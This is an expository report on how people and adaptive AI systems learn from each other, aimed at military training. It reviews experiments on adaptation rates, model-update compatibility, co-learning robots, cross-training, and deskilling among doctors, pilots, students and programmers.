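In experiments that Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, a person used a mouse or touchscreen to choose a number h, and a machine with a different goal chose a number m, which the person couldn't see. The screen showed a bar whose height was the person's score, and the person was told to make it as small as possible. The machine's own score, which it also tried to minimize, was ½m² − hm + h². Each of three groups of 20 people played against a different learning algorithm.

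The first algorithm adjusted m step by step to lower the machine's cost, at seven different rates. At the slowest rate, the pairs ended near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing alone. At the fastest, they ended near a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here the person) leads, knowing how the other will respond.

A simple example shows why. It keeps the machine's cost function from the experiment and gives the person an invented one, (h − 1)² + m². For any h, the machine does best with m = h. If the machine is slow, the person treats m as fixed and picks h = 1, and m gradually rises to 1. If it is fast, m follows h immediately, so the person is minimising (h − 1)² + h² and settles at h = 0.5. In the last row of the table, the machine commits to the rule m = 3h instead of its best response, m = h.

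| Machine's behaviour | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adapts slowly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Adapts fast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Commits to m = 3h | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

Fast adaptation helps the person here, as it did in the experiment, because a machine that reacts at once and predictably is easy to lead. It did harm in the cursor task, where each update was noisy and abrupt. Chasnov and colleagues also point out that people could not simply have been adjusting step by step as the machine did, because the adaptation rates would then not have affected where the pair ended up. People must have been taking the machine's reactions into account in some way.

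The second algorithm used a rule relating m to h. It made small changes to the rule, estimated people's strategy from their responses, and chose its best rule given that estimate. People adapted in turn, and the outcome moved in their favour at the machine's expense, so having a model of the person was not enough to give the machine control.

The third algorithm did gain control, using a cruder method. It tried two slightly different slopes in successive trials, compared its own cost under each, and shifted towards the slope with the lower cost. It never estimated what the person was trying to achieve. By the last round, the machine's costs were not significantly different from the lowest possible, and people's costs had risen. In the invented example, this procedure would keep making the rule steeper, to m = 3h and beyond.

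People played at a disadvantage, though, because they couldn't see the machine's number, didn't know its goal and couldn't refuse to play. The result also didn't differ significantly from the machine's optimum, but a test with 20 people could miss a modest difference. Still, a vendor who wants a low rejection rate could do much the same thing without meaning to manipulate anyone, by testing two ways of presenting recommendations each week and keeping the one staff officers reject less often.

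The information people see also affects the outcome. In a follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), people saw either their current cost or a small map of the costs around their current position, and the predicted outcome could change with the display. Showing people what nearby choices would cost might therefore be one of the easier ways to influence the result. The machine's adaptation rate may also matter when each side chooses more than one number. In simulations by Isa (2024) with 64 inputs for the simulated human and 128 for the machine, slow adaptation again led towards the Nash equilibrium and fast adaptation towards the Stackelberg one.

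### When the machine changes all at once

Most soldiers will encounter changes to a machine as a new version that arrives between shifts. In the nearest evidence from neural interfaces, the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that fully retraining a decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional adaptation allows about the same signs of skill as a decoder that never changes. The full retraining included changes to which neural signals the decoder used, as well as to their weights.

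*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) reports the equivalent finding for AI advice. People recruited online judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI system. For each object, a person could accept the advice or work out the answer alone, which was safer but earned less. The system's errors followed a learnable pattern, so people learned when to accept its advice. Partway through, the researchers replaced the system with a more accurate one. The team's score nevertheless fell if the new system made errors where people had learned to trust the old one, but rose if it added no such errors.

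Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

- compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update adds no new errors. The first section's classifier, whose 100 errors in 1,000 images all came at night, can serve as a test case. Say that 200 of the images are night images, and that the analysts check only those and correct every error they find there. Here are three possible updates:

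| Update | Model correct | Compatibility | Team correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 old errors remain at night, 30 new ones by day | 940 | 0.967 | 970 |
| 80 old errors remain at night, no new ones | 920 | 1.000 | 1,000 |
| 30 old errors remain at night, 30 new ones at night | 940 | 0.967 | 1,000 |

The second update is less accurate than the first but makes for a better team, as Bansal and colleagues argue can happen. The third has the same accuracy and compatibility as the first but does no harm, because its new errors fall where the analysts already look. The compatibility score compares the new model with the old one, but the team's performance depends on how the new model compares with what the analysts believe about it. If they had formed a wrong idea of the old classifier, even a score of 1 wouldn't make them safe.

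The score is also easy to misread. If an update gets 940 images right and 60 wrong, the score can't fall below 0.933, even if all 60 errors are new. A buyer who sees 0.967 might think the update is nearly perfect, when half of its errors are new. Knowing how many new errors there are and where they occur would be more useful to a unit than the score.

Developers can train a new model to be compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues add a term to the training objective that penalises errors more heavily in cases the old version got right, with a weight that sets how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. On data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, they could often make the new model much more compatible with little loss of accuracy. The method requires the old model's answers on the training cases. An army that switches vendors could usually collect those answers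 by running the old model before retiring it, but the new vendor would also have to use them.

The alternative is to retrain the people, or at least tell them where the new errors are. Otherwise they may take a long time to find them. After the first update in the table, the machine gets 30 of the 800 daytime images wrong. An analyst who spot-checks one daytime image in a hundred examines eight of every 1,000 images that arrive. At that rate, the analyst finds a new error about once in every 3,300 arriving images, and one error is hardly enough to reveal a pattern.

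### From cursors to military work

*Co adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange, applies the cursor result to programmers who can barely keep up with reading the code that AI writes for them. In it, François Bourquin, an AI specialist at the company, says, "It's the machine that waits, period." But a programmer with too much to read has a different problem from a person whose controls keep changing. People in the cursor experiment had one dot to follow whichever decoder they used, so the experiment didn't test workload.

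Sensor operation is the military work closest to these experiments. An operator who steers a camera while software smooths the movement gets immediate, continuous feedback, as the volunteers did. The advice to keep each adjustment moderate probably carries over, although the best rate will depend on equipment noise and the operator's experience. Madduri's volunteers were beginners with 80 minutes of practice. The compatibility score applies almost directly to work in which operators confirm labels on images, provided someone has a reliable answer key.

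Staff work is less like these experiments. A planner who drafts an assessment with a language model may wait weeks to learn whether it was sound, and several quite different drafts could be acceptable, so it is not obvious what it means for the old version to have been correct. A headquarters could still keep a file of past tasks, have experienced officers mark each version's answers as usable or not, and list the tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails. The marks would be rougher than labels on images, and a model whose answers vary between attempts would need several tries at each task. The experiments on learning rates are less useful to a planner because they depend on people seeing the effect of each action almost at once.

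Someone who supervises AI agents may see mostly reports and finished work, so they have to choose which actions to inspect, and they will naturally choose the kinds that went wrong before. An update that moved errors into the kinds they don't inspect would do the same damage as the daytime errors in the table. An agent's new version may also take actions the old one never took. The compatibility score leaves these out because they have no earlier result to compare with, so they need separate tests.

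## Experiments on people and machines practising as a team

In the cursor experiments, people could work out how their machine was changing only by watching a moving dot. A soldier training with a robot could get more help, because an instructor can design the practice so that each partner learns what the other can do. Several research groups have tested whether this kind of practice makes better teams.

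### A rescue robot that sends explanations

TNO, a Dutch research organisation that does work for the defence ministry, built a simulated earthquake zone for this purpose. For *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, Van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) had 45 people, some from the Netherlands Defence Academy, each work there with a robot. The person moved a figure around a map with the arrow keys, a program moved the robot, and the two carried victims to a command post. It took both of them to lift a jammed door or a badly wounded victim. Mud slowed anyone who crossed it, and an aftershock slowed anyone who wasn't standing in a doorway.

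The researchers deliberately left gaps in the participants' instructions and the robot's program. They didn't tell participants that doorways gave shelter or that jammed doors took two to open. The robot ignored mud at first and didn't help with badly wounded victims until the person prompted it.

The robot's behaviour gave everyone some clues. Shortly before an aftershock, for example, it went to the nearest doorway and stood there. For 22 people, such clues were the only help. The other 23 also received up to three learning activities, about five seconds apart, if they didn't react:

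- Explanation: the robot sent a message that it was taking shelter from an earthquake.
- Assignment: the robot asked the person to walk to the nearest doorway.
- Reflection: a message from headquarters asked why the robot might be standing there.

This second group could also use a menu to explain things to the robot or give it orders. After two training runs and a test run, everybody answered questions about the task and the robot.

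| What the person noticed or knew | With learning activities | Clues only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mud slowed the robot down | 15 of 23 | 7 of 22 |
| How to tell that an earthquake was coming | 18 of 23 (78%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Where the robot would shelter | 23 of 23 | 12 of 22 |
| Where to shelter themselves | 20 of 23 | 9 of 22 |
| The robot didn't know at first that some victims took two to carry | 14 of 23 | 14 of 22 |

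These counts come from the paper's tables. The counts for the mud question differ slightly in the text, but the reported test statistic fits the table.

The learning activities helped most where the robot's behaviour was easy to misread. Many people who had only clues thought that a robot standing in a doorway was doing nothing, and eleven people mistook the shaking screen, which was the earthquake itself, for the warning. Nearly everyone worked out the jammed doors without help. A soldier who sees an uncrewed vehicle stop at the edge of a wood faces a puzzle like that of the robot in the doorway, since the vehicle might have detected a mine or lost its data link. A short message could explain why it stopped.

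This understanding took effort, as people with the learning activities rated their mental load at 9.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 6.6 for the others. Their teams were caught by fewer aftershocks (an average score of 8.5 against 11.1), but no other team measure differed significantly, and neither did people's ratings of the collaboration. The messages may have contributed to the aftershock result, because they directed people to a doorway during the run. The questions afterwards are better evidence of learning because people answered them without the robot.

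Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that the extra effort might help the team if training lasted longer. It might, but this experiment also had little chance of finding a team benefit. Every team rescued all the victims, so that measure couldn't separate good teams from bad ones. People with the learning activities crossed mud 18 times on average, and the others 24 times. But individuals varied so much that an experiment with 45 people would detect a real gap of this size only about one time in four.

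The larger limit is that Van den Bosch and colleagues "focus on learning by the human partner only". They programmed the robot's changes in advance. Once somebody told it about mud, it planned routes around mud, and after carrying one victim jointly it always came to help. The menu also contained only correct advice, so nobody could teach the robot anything false. The experiment therefore can't show whether a machine picks up its partner's mistakes.

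Even this half of the problem was hard to measure. At the end, 14 of 44 people predicted that the robot would still take a route through mud. This could mean they didn't understand that the robot had learned, but the prediction may have been correct for anyone who had never told it about mud.

An earlier experiment had much the same outcome. According to TNO's *Human-AI Co-Learning*, a 2022 summary for the Dutch defence ministry, 35 people did a similar rescue task twice with a robot that a TNO employee secretly controlled. Between the runs, one group studied a report explaining the robot's actions and then wrote a new rule for it. Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022), in *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, reported that this group understood the robot better, but that the teams worked no more smoothly and performed no better.

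### Swapping roles

A person can also learn about a machine's job by doing it. Human teams call this cross-training. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, adapted it for a simple factory task in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Some people prefer to place all the screws first, while others want each one drilled before they place the next.

The robot's program stores two sets of numbers. The first is an estimate of how likely the person is to make each possible move in each situation. The second is a reward for each action the robot could take in each situation, and the program looks for the plan that collects the most reward over the whole task. Training then repeats three steps:

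1. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills. The program counts the person's moves and updates its probabilities.
2. In the rotation phase, the person drills, and the robot places screws in the way the program expects the person to. Each time the person takes an action, the program adds a fixed bonus to the reward for that action in that situation.
3. The program recalculates the robot's plan from the new numbers.

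In an invented example, one screw is in place, and the program starts as if it had already watched four people at this point, two of whom placed the middle screw next. If the trainee places the middle screw next three times in a row, the program's estimate of the chance of that move rises from 2/4 to 5/7, or 71%. Waiting starts with a reward of 1 and drilling with 0, and the bonus is 5. The first time the trainee drills at this point, the bonus raises the reward for drilling to 5, and the robot will probably stop waiting for the other screws.

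The rotation phase also helps the trainee. The robot places screws according to its current estimate of how the trainee works, so the trainee can see where that estimate is wrong.

Nikolaidis and Shah tested this with 36 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who trained with a virtual robot and then worked with a real one. The robot always started with a plan that conflicted with the person's stated preference. One group cross-trained, while people in the other kept their own roles and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. A standard learning algorithm used these ratings to adjust the robot's behaviour.

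After training, the robot's plan matched 96% of the drilling actions that the cross-trained people wanted, compared with 75% in the other group. Nikolaidis and Shah then looked at just the 20 people who liked to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one. Among these, the cross-trained people moved at the same time as the robot for 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the others. They waited for 7.2 seconds, compared with 10.2, which is 29% less. The paper gives 41%, which is how much longer the others waited.

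It is less clear that swapping roles caused the improvement. A person who drills shows the program what to do, while a bad rating only counts against one action, so the cross-trained group also supplied more information. Separating the two explanations would have required a third group that demonstrated the drilling but never watched the robot place screws. Nikolaidis and Shah also left completion time for later work, because it depended largely on how each person preferred to do the task.

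The robot seems to have done most of the adapting. Of the 36 people, 28 kept the preference they began with, so the plan must have changed to suit them. This risks over-fitting to one partner, and Nikolaidis and Shah expect that numbers tuned to one worker will not suit another.

The rotation phase might be valuable for soldiers because it makes them practise the part of the job that the machine normally does, which they otherwise stop practising. The experiment didn't look at this effect. An image analyst could label a morning's pictures with the classifier's output hidden, which would give the unit both a skill score and fresh labels that the classifier had not influenced. Some roles can't be fully swapped. For example, an operator could plan a drone's route by hand but couldn't replace it as a flying camera.

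### Practising under disturbances

A team that has practised one task until it does it well may still perform poorly when conditions change. Perturbation training tries to prevent this by having the team practise several variations of the task. In *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* (2017), Ramya Ramakrishnan, Chongjie Zhang and Julie Shah developed a version for a person and a robot who fight simulated fires together as wind and other conditions change.

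The robot learns a value for each action in each situation, which is a number for how well the task tends to go after that action. The training runs as follows:

1. The person and the robot practise the basic task together while the program builds up its values.
2. The trainer changes the conditions, and the pair practise again. The program stores a separate set of values for each variation.
3. When a new variation arrives, the robot tries out the stored sets, relies more on those that are working, and goes on adjusting them to the new conditions.

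An older method builds a new set of values for each new task and uses the stored sets only to guide its early attempts. The new method adjusts the stored sets directly, which is quicker, and speed matters because a person won't do thousands of practice rounds. In experiments with 48 people (the number given in Kumar and colleagues' review of co-learning research), the new method let a robot train with a person live, and the pairs performed well on variations they had not practised.

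These scores measure the whole team, so they don't show whether the person learned to handle a strong wind or only to follow a robot that could. An army could find out quite cheaply by including the loss of the machine among the disturbances in training. The team would practise for a failure that an enemy will try to cause, and the instructors would see how well the soldiers perform without the machine.

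### Agents trained with copies of themselves

Teams also gain and lose members, and some machines perform badly with a new partner. Researchers learned this mainly from cooperative games. Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, playing huge numbers of games with copies of themselves. This can produce an agent that beats people at chess or Go, but in a cooperative game the agent can come to depend on its partner doing exactly what a copy would do.

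In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues described a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. Both score if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers look alike and are worth 1 point, and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner, will settle on one of the nine because its copy always matches it. If it is paired with an agent from a separate training run, which has settled on one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. A sensible stranger picks the tenth lever because it is the only one that stands out, so two such strangers score 0.9 every time. Hu and colleagues changed the training so that agents couldn't rely on arbitrary choices among equivalent options.

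In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested AI agents with real people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and deliver soup. Agents that had trained by playing with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies and much worse with people. Agents that had trained with a simulated partner that imitated recorded human players did better with people.

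People's opinion of a machine partner also matters, as well as how they score with it. In 2021 Ho Chit Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, tested partners for Hanabi, a card game in which players see everybody's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. Twenty-nine people each played with an agent trained by Hu's method and with one that followed hand-written rules. The scores didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. Soldiers may well stop using a partner they dislike, even if they score well with it.

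Newer experiments have weakened the original finding by showing that self-play doesn't have to produce a poor partner if the training is varied enough. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent with a varied group of partners, including early versions that still played badly. It worked better with people than self-play agents did, without using any recordings of human play. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues went back to a single partner but trained their agents in an enormous number of computer-generated kitchen layouts. These agents also cooperated well with people they had never met.

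A buyer still can't infer that machines will work well with soldiers from how well they work with each other. A demonstration of twenty drones searching a valley together without a collision would provide almost no evidence of how they would respond to a tired corporal who gives orders late. The game experiments are also mostly about people adapting to an agent that has finished its training. They provide evidence about which machines are easy to learn to work with, but much less about what happens when the machine keeps learning.

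### Feedback and explanations

People can only learn when to rely on a partner if they find out whether it was right, and most experiments on AI advice don't provide that feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. The typical study had one session, no practice trials, about 30 tasks, and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

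Berger and colleagues compared the results by synergy, which is how far the person and AI together beat whichever of them does better alone. They express it in standard deviations, so 0.3 means three tenths of the usual spread in performance. A negative number means the team did worse than its better member did alone.

| Conditions compared | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
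| Those in which the AI explained its output | −0.31 | 0.30 |

In the second row, explanations went with the worst results when people got no feedback and the best results when they did. Berger and colleagues think that people need feedback to learn to check how reliable the AI is. This makes sense, because an explanation of a wrong answer can sound as convincing as one of a right answer, and someone who never sees the correct answer can't learn to tell them apart.

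The evidence for this is fairly limited. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 results, and its plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in some other way, such as having tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues checked this against the other study features recorded in the original meta-analysis, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

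Even with better AI, teams of people and AI still perform worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the latest large summary, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But they scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

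Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence than the first. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

If feedback matters as much as Berger and colleagues suspect, training is the best place for soldiers to learn when to trust a system. Exercise controllers know where they put the dummy launchers and can give an analyst the right answer within minutes, which is rarely possible in war.

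### Differences between learners

*Do We Learn From Each Other* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes three online experiments on how people and an AI learn from each other, including how working together could improve what each did independently afterwards. The task was to classify emotions, at which the people and the AI were about equally good and neither was excellent. These experiments come closer than the others in this section to the pair of unaided tests that co-learning calls for.

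Lu and colleagues found that people and AI can learn from each other, and they describe this as the first empirical evidence of effective co-learning within human-AI collaboration. This learning did not happen automatically. The AI's feedback and the way the researchers divided the work had unequal effects, some potentially harmful, on groups that differed in cognitive reflection, the habit of stopping to check the first answer that comes to mind. They affected learning in both directions, so a machine may learn more from some soldiers than from others in the same unit.

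An average can hide declines in individual soldiers' performance. Suppose a new workflow raises the unaided scores of half a platoon by 8 points and lowers those of the other half by 4. The platoon's average rises by 2 points, so the commander adopts the workflow even though it makes half the soldiers worse at working unaided.

In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025) had 288 people predict house prices with the help of an AI model. They distinguished between learning from the AI, which improves a person's own later predictions, and learning about the AI, which helps the person judge how much weight to give its advice. People learned more from models whose rules they could see, especially simple ones. They learned more about models with hidden or more complicated rules, because they became less inclined to dismiss good advice.

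The best design therefore depended on the person. Less able participants did best with visible rules of moderate complexity. The most able, who had less to learn from the model and whose main fault was ignoring it, did best when the rules were hidden. Jiang and colleagues measured the two kinds of learning on a single task about house prices, which is very different from military intelligence work. But the result suggests that recruits and experienced analysts may need different versions of the same tool, and that a recruit's version should show its rules even if this makes the recruit a little slower to accept good advice.

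### How many studies measured both learners

Experiments that test each partner alone are rare, though nobody seems to have counted them. Kumar and colleagues classify 84% of the papers they reviewed as two-way adaptation, but this describes how the system is meant to work, not whether anyone measured change on both sides. The most common measures were effectiveness, in 24 of 77 papers, and efficiency, in 15. Only two papers reported learning rates.

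The samples are small. Of the 77 papers, 23 gave no number of participants, some because they were purely theoretical, and another 15 had fewer than ten people. The average was about 20 people up to 2019 and about 32 after that. If an experimenter splits 20 people into two groups, the true difference between the groups must be about 1.3 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few training methods have an effect that large, so many of these studies could easily have missed a useful or harmful effect.

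None of the tasks listed in the review is described as military. They include serving in a simulated restaurant, playing Go, carrying a table and controlling an artificial hand. Search and rescue comes closest. The TNO experiments are a better guide to military training than most, because the defence ministry commissioned the first and some participants in the second came from a military academy.

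Van den Bosch and colleagues kept their task slow and the workload moderate so that people would have a chance to learn about the robot. People under a heavy load tend to focus on their own job and stop watching their partner. Soldiers in combat will often be under that kind of load, so they will probably have to learn how a machine behaves before the fighting starts, and find quiet time to learn it again after each update.

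## Trials that test human skill after working with AI

Soldiers who understand a machine well may still be unable to do the job without it, and testing them without the machine shows whether they can. Researchers have run such tests on doctors, airline pilots, schoolchildren, programmers and chess players. The doctors and pilots mostly had a skill already and could lose it, while the schoolchildren and programmers were trying to learn one.

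### Doctors who search with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the camera's video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, doctors used the software on some days and worked without it on others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with unaided colonoscopies from the three months after.

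The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. If lost skill caused the drop, the loss took about three months or less in doctors with an average of 27 years' experience.

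Other things changed at the same time, though. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 in periods of about the same length. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying, because they had no data on how long it took to withdraw the camera, which is when doctors inspect the bowel. The largest drops also came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

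The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason to doubt that lost skill alone explains the results. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. An analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such software usually raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, so the same doctors with similar patients should have done well above their earlier rate of 28.4% without AI. Lost skill alone could explain the shortfall only if the doctors had become so much worse that even with AI they did no better than they once had without it. A change in the patients or the workload would more simply explain the low rates both with and without AI.

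Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because they compare it with the unaided work of doctors whose skills have already declined. Data from centres that did not use AI over the same months would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across.

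| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual doctors, this group's unaided results were about the same after working with AI as before (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish drop corresponds to 0.69, which is below that range, so the experienced Norwegian doctors probably didn't have a lasting loss of that size.

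Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may not have lost any skill in the first place. The software didn't improve their results, so perhaps they never relied on it.

The Norwegian trial is weaker evidence on whether trainees learned as much as they should have. The less experienced doctors' colonoscopies before AI and after it were about 17 months apart on average. Trainees would normally be expected to improve in that time, but the trial had no group training without AI to show by how much. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. An unchanged score could therefore hide some never-skilling.

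### Which skills faded in the cockpit

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

Casner and colleagues had the pilots fly with and without each of three automated cockpit systems. The autopilot moves the controls, the flight director shows the pilot which way to steer, and the flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and switches to each new stage of the route.

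The pilots mostly kept their hand-flying skills. While approaching the airport area without autopilot or flight director, they missed 13 of 144 assigned courses, speeds and altitudes. They missed 5 of 144 with full automation, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both systems off.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without an error. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Fifteen of the 16 could still use the older radio equipment to reach the beacon. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next, which the computer normally tracks for them.

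Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots false instrument readings and disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. When one altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots said there was a problem, but five didn't check the other altimeters and drifted off their assigned altitude.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, and there was no comparison group that still navigated by hand, so the results show what the pilots couldn't do but not how much skill they had lost. The thinking tasks may also just have been harder. In a 1971 experiment that partly fills this gap, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments and retested them after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

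Hand-flying still depends on practice. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 airline pilots with contrasting amounts of practice fly a simulated approach and landing. The amount of practice and training significantly affected how they flew.

The pilots thought about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered most also made the most navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that the skill fades in people who stop following what the automation does. It may instead be that people who find it hard to concentrate navigate badly whether or not they follow the automation.

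### Better practice, worse exams

The clearest evidence on people who are still learning comes from a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions held there in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems and then took an exam on similar ones without any help. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice: textbooks and notes, an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, or a tutor based on the same model.

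The tutor's instructions were to ask for the student's own work first, give as little help as possible at the start, and never reveal the full solution. Teachers also gave it the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and advice on responding to them.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---:|---:|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
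| Tutor that withheld answers | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The two AI rows add the estimated effects to the textbook group's averages.)

Compared with the textbook group, students using the chatbot scored nearly half again as high in practice but 5.4 percentage points, or 17%, lower on the exam. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but exam scores were practically the same as with a textbook.

Unlike the chatbot, the tutor withheld answers and had correct ones to work from. The chatbot gave a correct answer only 51% of the time, so its errors might have misled students. Bastani and colleagues checked this by matching each exam problem with the practice problem it resembled. On practice problems where the chatbot often reasoned wrongly, its users did worse, but they didn't do significantly worse on the matching exam problems. Most of them had just asked for the answer, and they seem to have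 copied it without taking in the reasoning.

If copying was the problem, a more accurate model wouldn't solve it. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so students who copied from one would score even higher in practice but learn just as little.

The students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning and exam results. Those with the chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better. Soldiers' own reports of whether an AI system has helped them learn would probably be unreliable too.

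### Different ways of using the same assistant

Adults learning a tool for work can run into the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

People who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who hadn't scored 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them. The AI didn't make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks,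 while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

More than half the programmers had been writing code for at least seven years, and none were beginners. Those without AI did better on average at every level of experience. An experienced sergeant could likewise fail to learn a new system properly if an AI assistant does the work during the course.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

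| Way of using AI | People | Quiz score | Time (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
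| Repeatedly had AI find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the 67% average for people without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. But people chose their own methods, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Comparing 69% with 67% also favors the AI users, because the first figure covers only the top half of their group, and the top half of the group without AI would have averaged more than 67%. To test whether the better methods prevent all the harm, researchers would have to assign people to methods at random.

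The slowest group also learned the least. Its members spent half an hour repeatedly passing errors to the assistant, and they may well have felt they were working hard. A training record can easily capture time spent on a task, but that wouldn't have shown who was learning.

Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant. They expect a greater loss of learning with AI agents, because users don't have to think about what to ask at each step. Agents now do much of this work in software companies, so the current loss may be larger than the experiment measured.

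### Players who improved

Go and chess players have trained with programs stronger than any human, and many appear to have benefited. Professionals compete without computer help, so each game tests their unaided skill. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then rose after the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

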